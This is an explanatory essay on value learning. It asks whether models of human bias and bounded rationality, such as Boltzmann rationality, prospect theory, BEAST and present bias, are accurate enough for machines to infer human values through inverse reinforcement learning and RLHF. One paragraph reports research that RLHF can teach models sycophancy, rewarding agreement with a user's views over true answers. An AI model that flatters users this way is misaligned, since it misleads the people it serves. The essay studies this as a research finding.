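# Are models of human bias and bounded rationality accurate enough for AI to learn human values?

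## How machines infer values from behaviour, and what they must assume about people

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from what they do or say. The older approach is to write the goal down by hand, but nobody knows how to do that for most of what people care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer can write a formula over a robot's sensor readings that roughly captures a clean table, but a robot that maximises the formula often does something its owner did not want.

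Behaviour is an appealing substitute for a formula specifying human values because it is plentiful, but it is only indirect evidence of those values. People forget things, put things off and leave pre-ticked boxes ticked. A machine that learns from behaviour therefore needs a model of how people's desires lead to actions, including mistakes. Psychologists and behavioural economists have spent decades developing such models, mostly for other purposes, and researchers disagree about whether they are accurate enough for machines to learn human values.

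### Reward functions and two ways of learning them

A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes or actions to represent what a person wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the function, and a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Reward inference instead works backwards from behaviour or feedback to a reward function that could have produced it.

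Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers values from observed sequences of actions. The observer records which situations a person was in and what the person did in each, then searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person behaves optimally and found a difficulty that remains today, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then worse than another. They chose among the candidates with a rule of thumb, preferring functions that separated the observed behaviour as much as possible from the alternatives. IRL is attractive because it can draw on so much data. Steinhardt and Evans point out in an essay on its pitfalls that any record of human behaviour is a potential source,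 from click logs to history books.

The second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements rather than their actions. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a program controlled a simulated robot or played a video game. Contractors watched two clips of its behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give scores that predicted their picks. The program then trained to earn high scores from the reward model, and the contractors compared new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify with a formula.

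With language models, people judge written answers instead of clips. The method reached commercial products in January 2022, when OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for developers, according to the company's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. Human judges are still used. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI uses "AI trainers" to test and improve its systems. A model's values can also come from sources other than ratings. For example, Anthropic also trains its Claude models with a written constitution that describes how the company intends them to behave.

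Both methods depend on a human model, the assumed rule that says how a person with a given reward function would behave. Without one, behaviour provides no evidence about reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. From the same trip, an observer who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer a taste for walking, while one who allows that the person may not have known them will infer that the person wanted a drink.

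Nobody has a complete model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that having one would amount to answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use a much simpler model, some version of the assumption that people do what is best for them, with some noise.

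### Boltzmann rationality

The most common version is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, wrote it in a form that covers many kinds of behaviour at once. Suppose a person with reward function r faces a set of options C. The probability that the person picks option c is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

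The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the best option. The choice set C contains the two options shown in a comparison, or every course of action the person could have taken in a demonstration, which nobody lists. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to someone who switches a robot off in a panic. The person could have pressed the button or left it alone, and pressing it is evidence that what the robot was about to do had a low reward.

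With two options the formula shrinks to the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

With β = 1, a person picks A about 73% of the time if it is better for them by 1, 88% if it is better by 2, and 95% if it is better by 3. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. RLHF runs the calculation in reverse and infers how much better one answer is from how often people prefer it. RLHF used this model in 2017, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) still gives it as the standard one.

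In 2017, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a contractor answers completely at random. They did this because people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the right answer is, whereas the formula has the error rate approach zero as the gap in reward widens. They also added up reward over a clip without discounting, which amounts to assuming that raters do not care when in the clip something happens. These are small psychological hypotheses, and every system of this kind contains some, whether or not its designers think of them that way.

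### One set of choices, two opposite preferences

Suppose a shopper who often orders from the same website picks delivery option A over option B in 80% of orders. The odds are 4 to 1, so under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 the inferred advantage of A is ln 4, or about 1.39. The shopper prefers A, apparently by a good margin.

Now suppose that the website preselects A, and that preselection adds 2 to the pull of whichever option has it. The observed 1.39 is then A's true advantage plus 2, so the true advantage is about -0.61. The same orders now imply that the shopper prefers B and would pick A only about 35% of the time on a form with nothing preselected.

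A pull of 2 is on the strong side. A meta-analysis by researchers at Columbia Business School and elsewhere pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found that defaults shift decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. By a standard conversion, that is roughly 1.1 to 1.2 on the scale used here. In this example, a default of average strength would therefore not reverse the conclusion, but it would leave A ahead by only about 0.2 and the shopper close to indifferent.

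If the observer assumes the wrong β, the inferred advantage of A changes in size, but A still ranks first. The advantage is 0.69 with β = 2 and 2.77 with β = 0.5. In a simple comparison like this one, a mistake about how noisy people's choices are cannot reverse the inferred preference, but missing a bias can.

Random errors average out over many observations because, once reward is taken into account, they are as likely to favour one option as the other. A systematic bias, which is a departure from the best choice in a predictable direction, does not average out, and more data makes the observer more certain of the wrong number. The standard error on the observer's estimate of 1.39 for the shopper falls from about 0.25 after 100 orders to about 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate is still wrong by 2.

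Raters have biases of this sort too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a theoretical paper from 2026, examines their tendency to reward answers that agree with the views in the question over answers that are true. It finds that a reward model fitted to such ratings can learn to reward agreement, even when the data include questions from both sides of an issue. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the formula, which uses one fixed β for every rater and every question. This treats all departures from reward as uniform noise, so any bias ends up in the learned reward.

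The problem is harder to spot when choices unfold over time. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper. Each day she can wait or work, and working lowers her utility by 1. An observer tries to infer how much she values finishing. Alice waits until the last possible day. If the observer assumes she chooses optimally apart from random noise, six days of waiting make the observer nearly certain that finishing is worth less than 1 to her. When she does finish, the estimate jumps back to about where it began, because the observer can explain the whole sequence only as a lot of noise. Steinhardt and Evans also tried a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. With that model, the observer never became confident that Alice did not care about finishing.

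### Bounded rationality

The idea that human error has causes and patterns is much older than value learning. Economists used to assume that people pick the best available option. From the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that nobody has the time, memory, attention or computing power for this, and that people search until they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. Bounded rationality means decision-making under such limits. From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that many human errors run in a consistent direction. In prospect theory, their account of risky choices, people give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. In their Linda problem, people read about a bright, outspoken woman with a history of activism. Most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every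 feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Boltzmann rationality arguably belongs to this tradition. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a satisficing agent, whose choices fall short of the best by a set amount on average, and assume nothing else about how its choices are distributed. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a similar result by Ortega and Braun, whose agent starts out indifferent between its actions and has a limited amount of energy, measured by β, for finding out which ones are most rewarding. Researchers have also used the formula with some success to explain how people bet and how they look at advertisements. But both derivations describe a person who falls short of the best in no particular direction, so the formula captures the limits Simon described but not the patterns that Kahneman and Tversky found.

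### Three things "accurate" can mean

A human model can be accurate in three different senses, and it can be accurate in one without being accurate in the others. Adding the missing biases seems a natural fix, but a model that gets more of them right may not be more accurate in every sense.

A model of human behaviour is predictively accurate if it forecasts what people do, structurally accurate if it correctly describes the process that produces the behaviour, and normatively accurate if it correctly separates the values in the behaviour from the mistakes. Reward inference requires normative accuracy, but most tests of such models in psychology measure predictive accuracy.

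Pension defaults show that a model can fit people's choices without identifying everything that matters to them. Many American employers enrol staff in a retirement plan at a preset contribution rate, and many employees never change it. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, model this by giving each employee a preference over contribution rates and an "as-if" cost of leaving the default. Employees behave as if opting out cost them that much, and the model fits their choices when the cost is set to the right size. The cost may be real, in the form of paperwork and mental effort. It may be partly an illusion, if employees overestimate the effort. Or employees may never have thought about the question, in which case the whole as-if cost reflects a mistake. Goldin and Reck show that standard methods can recover the preferences and the as-if cost from choice data,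 but not the share of the cost that matters to the employee, because the choices look the same in all three cases.

The employer's best policy depends on the missing number, the real part of the as-if cost. In the firm they studied, the threshold was 8% of the as-if cost, about $160 for the median employee, assuming that employees who do choose a rate choose well. If the real part is smaller than that, the best policy is to make employees choose for themselves; if it is larger, the best policy is the default that the fewest people would leave. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, had compared explanations based on opt-out costs, procrastination, inattention and anchoring, and concluded that almost any default rate could be optimal under some combination of theory and view of welfare. They still found fairly robust support for two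 very different rates, zero and the highest rate the employer matches.

The shopper's case has the same gap. The pull of 2 might come entirely from inattention, or part of it might reflect the real inconvenience of changing the form. If that part is more than about 31% of the pull, the shopper is better off staying with A.

A correct description of how people decide narrows the range of reasonable answers about what they value, but it does not by itself show which parts of the process are errors. Goldin and Reck cite two studies in which the apparent cost of switching fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once the researchers allowed for inattention. But they add that a planner who knows that people are reluctant to pay attention must still decide how much of a burden paying attention would really be for them.

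### The claim, and why it matters

The claim to be tested is that better models of people will steadily improve how accurately machines infer values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) makes the strongest version of this claim, that under certain assumptions "refining the human model will monotonically improve the accuracy of the learned reward". If that holds widely, each advance in the psychology of decision-making also improves value learning, even without a perfect theory.

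In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan observe that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, it cannot recover the correct reward from their behaviour when the reward is unknown. This is hard to dispute. They also say that their own model should lead to better reward learning because it predicts people better, but they leave that for future work. This second claim is doubtful, because ruling out models that predict badly does not show that the better of two predictors will infer values more accurately.

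Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how a model can predict behaviour well and still get a person's values wrong. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the task serves the goal would drop it below 99%. Anyone who ranks models by their predictions would then pick the one with the wrong value. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that real data are richer, and that the way a person does a task shows what it is for. They are not reassured, because cruder models have predicted better than models that seem to capture an underlying mechanism before. In language, for example, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models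 built on it.

The hopeful researchers include Hong and colleagues, as well as Chan, Critch and Dragan. In the simulations Chan, Critch and Dragan ran for *Human irrationality* (2021), knowing only the type of a person's bias, without its exact strength, often gave much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The doubters include Skalse and Abate, who prove that even mild errors about how people discount the future can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward, and Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 experiments, who objects that the hard part is defining what counts as a mistake.

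How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. As Skalse and Abate note, a machine that only has to imitate people can work with a wrong model of their values, as long as it imitates them accurately. It will copy their mistakes too, and do about as well as they do. A machine meant to do better must identify which parts of their behaviour not to copy. Steinhardt and Evans consider systems far more powerful than any person, acting on a much wider scale.

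Suppose the shopper actually prefers B by 0.61. Using the preselected form without the machine's help, the shopper still orders B 20% of the time, and a machine that imitates the shopper would do the same. A machine that infers an advantage of 1.39 for A, and always orders the option it infers is better, would never order B.

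## How well behavioural theories predict human choices in experiments

Psychologists and economists have tested their models of choice mostly by using them to predict choices between gambles. Gambles are useful for this because the experimenter sets every prize and probability, so each theory makes a numerical prediction that the data can contradict. For choices between simple lotteries, the best models capture more than 90% of what is predictable about how a group of people will choose.

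### Models of risk and delay

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of risky choice, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory keeps that structure but bends the parts. Besides giving losses extra weight, it assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, then has the value

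$$V = w(p)\,v(x), \qquad v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The loss-aversion parameter λ is the extra weight on losses, and γ and δ control how the model distorts probabilities. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2021) fitted a close variant to lottery valuations by students in Zurich and estimated α at 0.8 for gains, γ at 0.5 and δ at 0.9.

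A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value (the average payout over many plays) of $2.50. Under the Zurich estimates, that chance gets a weight of 0.23, and a person would find the gamble as attractive as a sure $4.00. A 90% chance of $25 gets a weight of 0.73 and is as attractive as a sure $16.86, well below its expected value of $22.50. The same person therefore pays more than the expected value for an unlikely gain and less than it for a likely one. The pattern reverses for losses, where people pay more than the expected loss to remove a small chance of losing but take risks to avoid a likely loss. Psychologists call these four tendencies the fourfold pattern.

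Loss aversion affects choices when a gamble mixes gains and losses. If losses weigh twice as much as equal gains (λ = 2), and we ignore probability weighting and the curvature of the value function, a person will refuse a gamble with even chances of winning and of losing $10 until the possible win reaches $20.

Models of impatience also take a simple rule and bend part of it. If people discounted the future at a constant rate, an extra week's delay would matter as much a year from now as it does today. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that arrives after t days is worth r/(1 + kt) now, where k measures impatience, so the first days of delay cost the most. Economists often use a simpler version with a present-bias factor b, which shrinks everything that is not immediate:

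$$U = r_0 + b\,(d\,r_1 + d^2 r_2 + d^3 r_3 + \dots)$$

Here r₀ is the reward today, r₁ the reward tomorrow and so on, and d is an ordinary daily discount factor. Suppose b is 0.7 and d is close enough to 1 to ignore. Offered $100 today or $120 in a week, the person compares 100 with 84 and takes the $100. If both options are a year later, the person compares 70 with 84 and prefers to wait, but will want to switch when the year is up. The factor b also explains how Alice, in Steinhardt and Evans's example, can keep putting off a paper she wants to finish, because doing the work tomorrow always looks 30% less unpleasant than doing it today.

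The large prediction studies are about gambles, so they are no test of whether b is a good description of impatience.

### How much there is to predict

People are only partly predictable, so a raw error figure is hard to interpret. When Fudenberg and colleagues used prospect theory to predict how much each student would value each lottery, the mean squared error was 68.43. They proposed judging such a figure by completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

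$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

Their data contained 8,906 valuations of 50 lotteries by 179 students. The naive rule, that everyone values a lottery at its expected value, had an error of 103.81. To estimate the irreducible error, they predicted each valuation from the average of other valuations of the same lottery. This gave an error of 65.58, and no prediction based only on the prizes and probabilities can do much better. Prospect theory removed 35.38 of the 38.23 points of reducible error, a completeness of 92%. For comparison, a well-known model of how people try to imitate random sequences, such as coin flips, had a completeness of 14%.

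A score of 92% means that another theory using the same information could predict only slightly better. But nearly all of prospect theory's remaining error comes from variation among valuations of the same lottery. An economist forecasting average behaviour can treat this variation as noise, but some of it reflects the individual preferences that an AI would be trying to learn.

Fudenberg and colleagues admit that it is hard to know whether prospect theory scores well because it matches how people behave or because it is flexible enough to mimic almost any pattern. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang proposed a companion measure, restrictiveness, based on how well a theory fits synthetic data. A theory's good fit to real behaviour is more impressive if the theory fits most synthetic data badly. This matters for reward inference because a model of a person that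 can explain any behaviour as bias puts few limits on what the person might value.

### Prediction competitions

Predicting choices in new problems is a harder test than fitting old ones, and prospect theory has done less well at it. No prospect-theory model reached the top ten in CPC15, a choice-prediction competition, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). The winner was a small extension of the BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools") model.

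BEAST simulates people choosing between two gambles and does not use a probability-weighting curve. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes a simulation of 4,000 people, each with slightly different habits. Each person adds the difference between the gambles' expected values, the difference between the averages of a few imagined outcomes for each gamble, and random noise. The person chooses gamble A if the total is above zero and gamble B if it is below. The simulated people imagine outcomes in four ways, not all of which follow the stated odds.

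A 10% chance of $32 has an expected value of $3.20, slightly more than a sure $3. With the Zurich estimates, prospect theory values the gamble at about $5.12 and predicts that people will take it over the $3. In BEAST, someone who imagines five outcomes at the true odds has a 59% chance of seeing no win, and will then usually take the $3. The theories also differ on the cause of people's choices. In prospect theory, people respond to a distorted weight on the 10% chance, while in BEAST many go wrong because they consider too few cases.

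The next competition, CPC18, covered 270 pairs of lotteries. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes its design and result. The data included 694,500 decisions by 926 people, mostly students at two Israeli universities. Each person saw 30 pairs and chose 25 times in each. After the fifth choice, they saw what both options had paid. In some pairs, the probabilities were hidden. The full set could reproduce 14 classic anomalies from the literature. Teams trained their models on 210 pairs and predicted the share of people choosing each option in the other 60.

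The organisers received twenty models by the deadline. They converted each model's error into an equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people one would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner, a machine-learning system that took BEAST's predictions and a set of psychological features as inputs, scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2.

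Plonsky and colleagues then compared the theories on choices with known odds before any feedback, conditions that should have favoured prospect theory. On 48 new problems, BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100, so its predictions of the share of people choosing an option were typically off by about 10 percentage points. A version of prospect theory with random errors in choice was off by about 14 points. A version without random errors was off by about 37, no better than a prediction based on watching a single person choose.

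The gap between the two versions of prospect theory shows that even a theory with sophisticated biases predicts choices very poorly if it leaves out noise. Boltzmann rationality is often criticised for treating every departure from the best choice as noise, but a human model for reward inference needs noise as well as biases.

### Nearly ten thousand gambles

With only a few hundred problems to learn from, a machine-learning system depends heavily on theory. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), collected choices on 9,831 problems. Their dataset, called Choices13k despite the smaller number, has more than 30 times as many problems as the largest earlier one. They then examined how much each assumption in the classic theories reduces accuracy.

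They did this by building the assumptions into neural networks. One network had to follow the structure of expected utility theory but could learn any utility curve. Another had to follow the original form of prospect theory but could learn any utility and weighting curves. Both turned values into choice probabilities with the same exponential formula as Boltzmann rationality. A third network took in both gambles at once and could combine the information in any way. The results on problems not used to train the networks were as follows.

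| What the model allows | Problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Any utility curve (expected utility theory) | 81.41% |
| Any utility curve and any probability weighting (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| Any use of the information about both gambles | 84.81% |
| A mixture of two utility curves and two weighting curves | 84.15% |

On this rather crude measure, probability weighting improves on expected utility theory by less than one percentage point. The learned weighting curve overweighted small probabilities, but much less than the curves used in most applications of prospect theory. None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory on these data.

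Predictions improved most when models stopped assuming that people value each gamble separately and let a gamble's value depend on the alternatives. This conflicts with the usual assumption in reward inference that each outcome has a fixed score. Perhaps people have stable values that the comparison distorts, or perhaps they have no single value for a gamble. The unconstrained network's accuracy can't settle this, because it would predict equally well in both cases.

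The mixture model in the last row raises a similar problem but is easier to interpret. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse, and two probability-weighting curves, one straight and one that overweights small probabilities. Two small neural networks take the pair of gambles as input and set the blend of curves, so the model is loss-averse in some problems and hardly at all in others. If people behave this way, it is unclear which curve expresses their real attitude to losses. Peterson and colleagues do not claim to know, and write that turning their description into a normative theory, or into an account of the mental process, will take further human ingenuity.

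### Combining theory with machine learning

The final version of the CPC18 study is *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, November 2025). Plonsky and colleagues call the winning system BEAST-GB, after its gradient-boosting algorithm, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They tested it on two more datasets, and it beat the neural networks of Peterson and colleagues and dozens of behavioural theories.

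On Choices13k, the original BEAST had a completeness of 65.8%. A version retrained on those data reached 88.3%, about the same as the unconstrained neural network, while BEAST-GB exceeded 92%. Plonsky and colleagues also removed the psychological inputs to test whether the algorithm could learn the same regularities from the data. Its predictions got significantly worse, even though it was trained on about 9,000 problems.

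The third dataset reversed the ranking of the theories. The researchers He, Analytis and Bhatia had assembled it from 15 sets of experiments to compare 53 behavioural models. It contains only simple lotteries without feedback, including many where one option has a far higher expected value than the other. BEAST, which had clearly beaten prospect theory in CPC18, reached a completeness of only 36%, while a version of prospect theory reached 93.8%. BEAST-GB did slightly better, at 94.8%, although it used BEAST's poor predictions as one of its inputs. Those predictions were too extreme or not extreme enough, but they ranked the problems in roughly the right order, and the algorithm could correct how extreme they were.

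These percentages are not directly comparable with the 92% of Fudenberg and colleagues. Plonsky and colleagues measure improvement over random guessing, which is easier to beat than expected value. They also predict the share of a group that picks an option, and the same share can result from different preferences. If half of a group picks A, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly want A and the other half B.

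Results for strategic games are similar to those for gambles. A 2025 analysis covered more than 90,000 choices in 2,400 matrix games, where each player's payoff depends on both players' choices. The Nash equilibrium of standard game theory had a completeness of only 22%. A behavioural model in which players think one step ahead, dislike risk and make random errors reached 82%, and a deep neural network scored higher still.

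Behavioural theory helps with prediction even when there is plenty of data, but this is weaker evidence that any one theory describes how people decide. BEAST and prospect theory give quite different accounts of that process, and each predicts better than the other on some set of gambles. The best predictor is an algorithm that can draw useful information from a theory even when that theory predicts poorly.

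### Prospect theory's patterns without risk

Even if prospect theory predicted every choice, it would be unclear whether its curves describe what people want or the mistakes they make. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two.

Participants priced sets of 100 boxes. In one task, 10 boxes held $25 each and 90 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents, so the set offered a 10% chance of $25. Under the other rule, the computer opened all the boxes and paid the average, a certain $2.50. Oprea calls this second version a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery. It contains the same information but no risk, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value, and any price other than $2.50 is a mistake that costs money.

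In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. They priced the mirrors almost exactly as they did the lotteries. They overvalued the sets with few $25 boxes, undervalued the sets with many, and did the reverse with losses. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong, although people who chose cautiously had nothing to lose in the mirrors.

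People who showed the patterns strongly in mirrors tended to show them strongly in lotteries too (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, as a theory of risk preferences would predict. The effects were weaker but still present among university students playing for five times as much money. Their fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and their loss aversion was 54% as strong.

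Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes made when something is hard to value. On this view, they are weak evidence of anyone's taste for risk, and policymakers should not rely on them when judging what is good for people. The same may apply to impatience. Oprea cites work with Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber that used a similar method and traced hyperbolic discounting mainly to complexity.

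Whether prospect theory's curves describe a person's tastes or mistakes matters when a machine acts for that person. Suppose someone values a 90% chance of $25 at $16.86, and a buyer offers $20 for the ticket. Prospect theory predicts that the person will sell. If the curves describe the person's tastes, the machine should sell too. If they describe mistakes, and the person would otherwise care only about the average payout, the machine should keep the ticket, which pays $22.50 on average. The theory predicts a sale in both cases, so a more accurate prediction would not help the machine choose. Formal proofs show that this problem extends well beyond lotteries.

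### The dispute over the experiment

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu think the experiment mostly measured confusion. In their re-analysis, which Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, three quarters of participants got at least one comprehension question about the payment rules wrong. Among the rest, the median price of a mirror was its expected value, while the median prices of lotteries followed prospect theory.

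Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants in Oprea's data valued a set with a few winning boxes above a set with many, for example a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, while about 3% did something similar in earlier studies. He also noted that careless answers alone produce the fourfold pattern. On a scale from $0 to $25, a person who answers at random will on average overvalue a set worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

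Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that Banki et al.'s result depends on their use of the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average prices of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and highly significantly so in every task. About three quarters of all departures went that way. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each wrong answer before going on. On the mirror questions, the error rate fell by more than half from the first question to the last.

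The medians and the averages are compatible, because the typical participant who made no errors priced mirrors correctly, while those who priced them incorrectly mostly erred in the direction that prospect theory describes. The two sides disagree about how to interpret those pricing errors. In a revised abstract from July 2025, Wu and the other critics attribute the correlation to noise as well. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, argues that calling it noise concedes his point, because the mirrors were meant to detect hasty and inattentive valuation.

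Simpler experiments could settle part of this, but their results conflict so far. Simonsohn reports that Wu asked people to choose between two options and found that their choices differed greatly between lotteries and mirrors. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which such choices were nearly identical for lotteries and mirrors.

The critics have a good case that Oprea's figure of 97% is too high for people who understand the task. Most participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions priced mirrors at expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts, and random answers make the two sets of prices look more alike. The critics' evidence is much weaker on whether these patterns are mistakes, which is what matters for value learning. People could show the patterns only when they face real risk and still be making mistakes about risk.

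In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the patterns can occur without risk but says that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived their curves partly from general facts about perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature, and they wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility had unacceptable consequences. On this reading, prospect theory was always a theory of error. In 2001, Wakker had worked on a method that treats it as one, by subtracting loss aversion and probability weighting from people's choices to recover their "true tastes".

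That is close to what a value-learning machine would have to do, and it requires an assumption that can't be read off the choices themselves, namely that without these distortions people would want what expected utility theory prescribes. Researchers have looked for signs of error that do not depend on such an assumption, and one possible sign is people's own doubt about whether they chose what was best for them. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* discusses a 2026 experiment that tested doubt as a signal of error in choices between lotteries. Recent work on risky choice has also compared three methods for finding decisions that people could improve. The methods identified different decisions and gave conflicting results about which attitudes to risk were legitimate.

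## Whether the models hold for other people, tasks and settings

Researchers have mostly tested models of choice on the same kinds of people and questions they fitted them to. An AI that infers values might have to take a model fitted to students pricing lotteries and apply it to a pensioner choosing a phone contract. This would work only if the model's parameters are much the same for everyone, or if the AI can estimate them separately for each person and kind of decision.

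### How much loss aversion varies

The textbook figure for loss aversion is λ = 2.25, meaning that a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman published it in 1992 as the median for 25 graduate students, who made choices with no real money at stake. Economists still use it in simulations of financial markets. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and estimated the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

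That narrow interval describes only the average. In the working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), the middle half of the estimates runs from 1.34 to 2.38, the lowest is 0.04 and the highest is 23.46. Each estimate summarises a whole group, so individuals must differ by more than this. Some of the spread is sampling error, but after allowing for it, Brown and colleagues still find a standard deviation of about 0.74 between papers. On their model, this implies that roughly 95% of papers would report a typical λ between 0.9 and 3.8.

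The estimate also depends on how individual results are summarized. In 85 cases the researchers reported both the mean and the median of the same set of individual estimates. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few people's extreme values raise the mean. Refitting a single version of prospect theory to the raw data from 17 articles, in an earlier meta-analysis, produced an estimate of only 1.31.

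A machine could adjust for this variation if it could predict it from something observable, such as a person's occupation or the kind of reward. But Brown and colleagues found few study features associated with substantially higher or lower estimates. They also had little evidence on rewards other than money. Of the 185 studies in the 150 articles, 154 used monetary rewards and two used health.

A person is offered a bet with even chances of winning $18 or losing $10. Ignoring the other parts of prospect theory, someone with λ = 1.34 accepts because the win is above $13.40, while someone with λ = 2.38 refuses because it is below $23.80. If the person refuses, a machine that assumes λ = 2.38 can explain the choice by loss aversion alone. A machine that assumes 1.34 has to find another reason, perhaps a moral objection to gambling, and might then steer the person away from bets they would have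 liked.

### Impatience about money and about work

Estimates of present bias depend heavily on what people are waiting for. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates of the present-bias factor b from 28 articles. In every experiment, participants split a budget between an earlier and a later date at several interest rates, and the researchers estimated b from the splits.

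The working paper by Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) put the average estimate of present bias at about 0.95 overall, where 1 means no present bias. The average was 0.98 for money, which they could not distinguish from 1, and 0.88 for tedious work. Another way of averaging gave 0.99 for money and 0.91 for work. About 77% of the estimates were below 1, and the chart of them runs from 0.6 to 1.1. There were also signs that researchers were somewhat more willing to report present bias than its absence. Three methods of correcting for this gave values for work of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99.

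A factor of 0.7, which makes people take $100 today over $120 in a week, is therefore at the strong end. At 0.95, the delayed $120 is worth $114 and the person waits. The difference between money and work is a bigger problem for reward inference. Suppose a machine estimates Alice's present bias from her choices about money, gets b = 0.98, and then observes her putting off her paper day after day. The machine will tend to infer that she doesn't care much about finishing, because so little present bias can't explain the delay. Skalse and Abate's proof about discounting suggests that this problem isn't limited to this example.

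One explanation is that the monetary experiments vary when people receive money, while theories of discounting are about when people enjoy or suffer something, and nobody has to spend money on the day it arrives. If so, the figure for work is closer to the truth. But b also seems to depend on small details of the procedure. Imai and colleagues found more present bias when participants got the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they got it later the same day.

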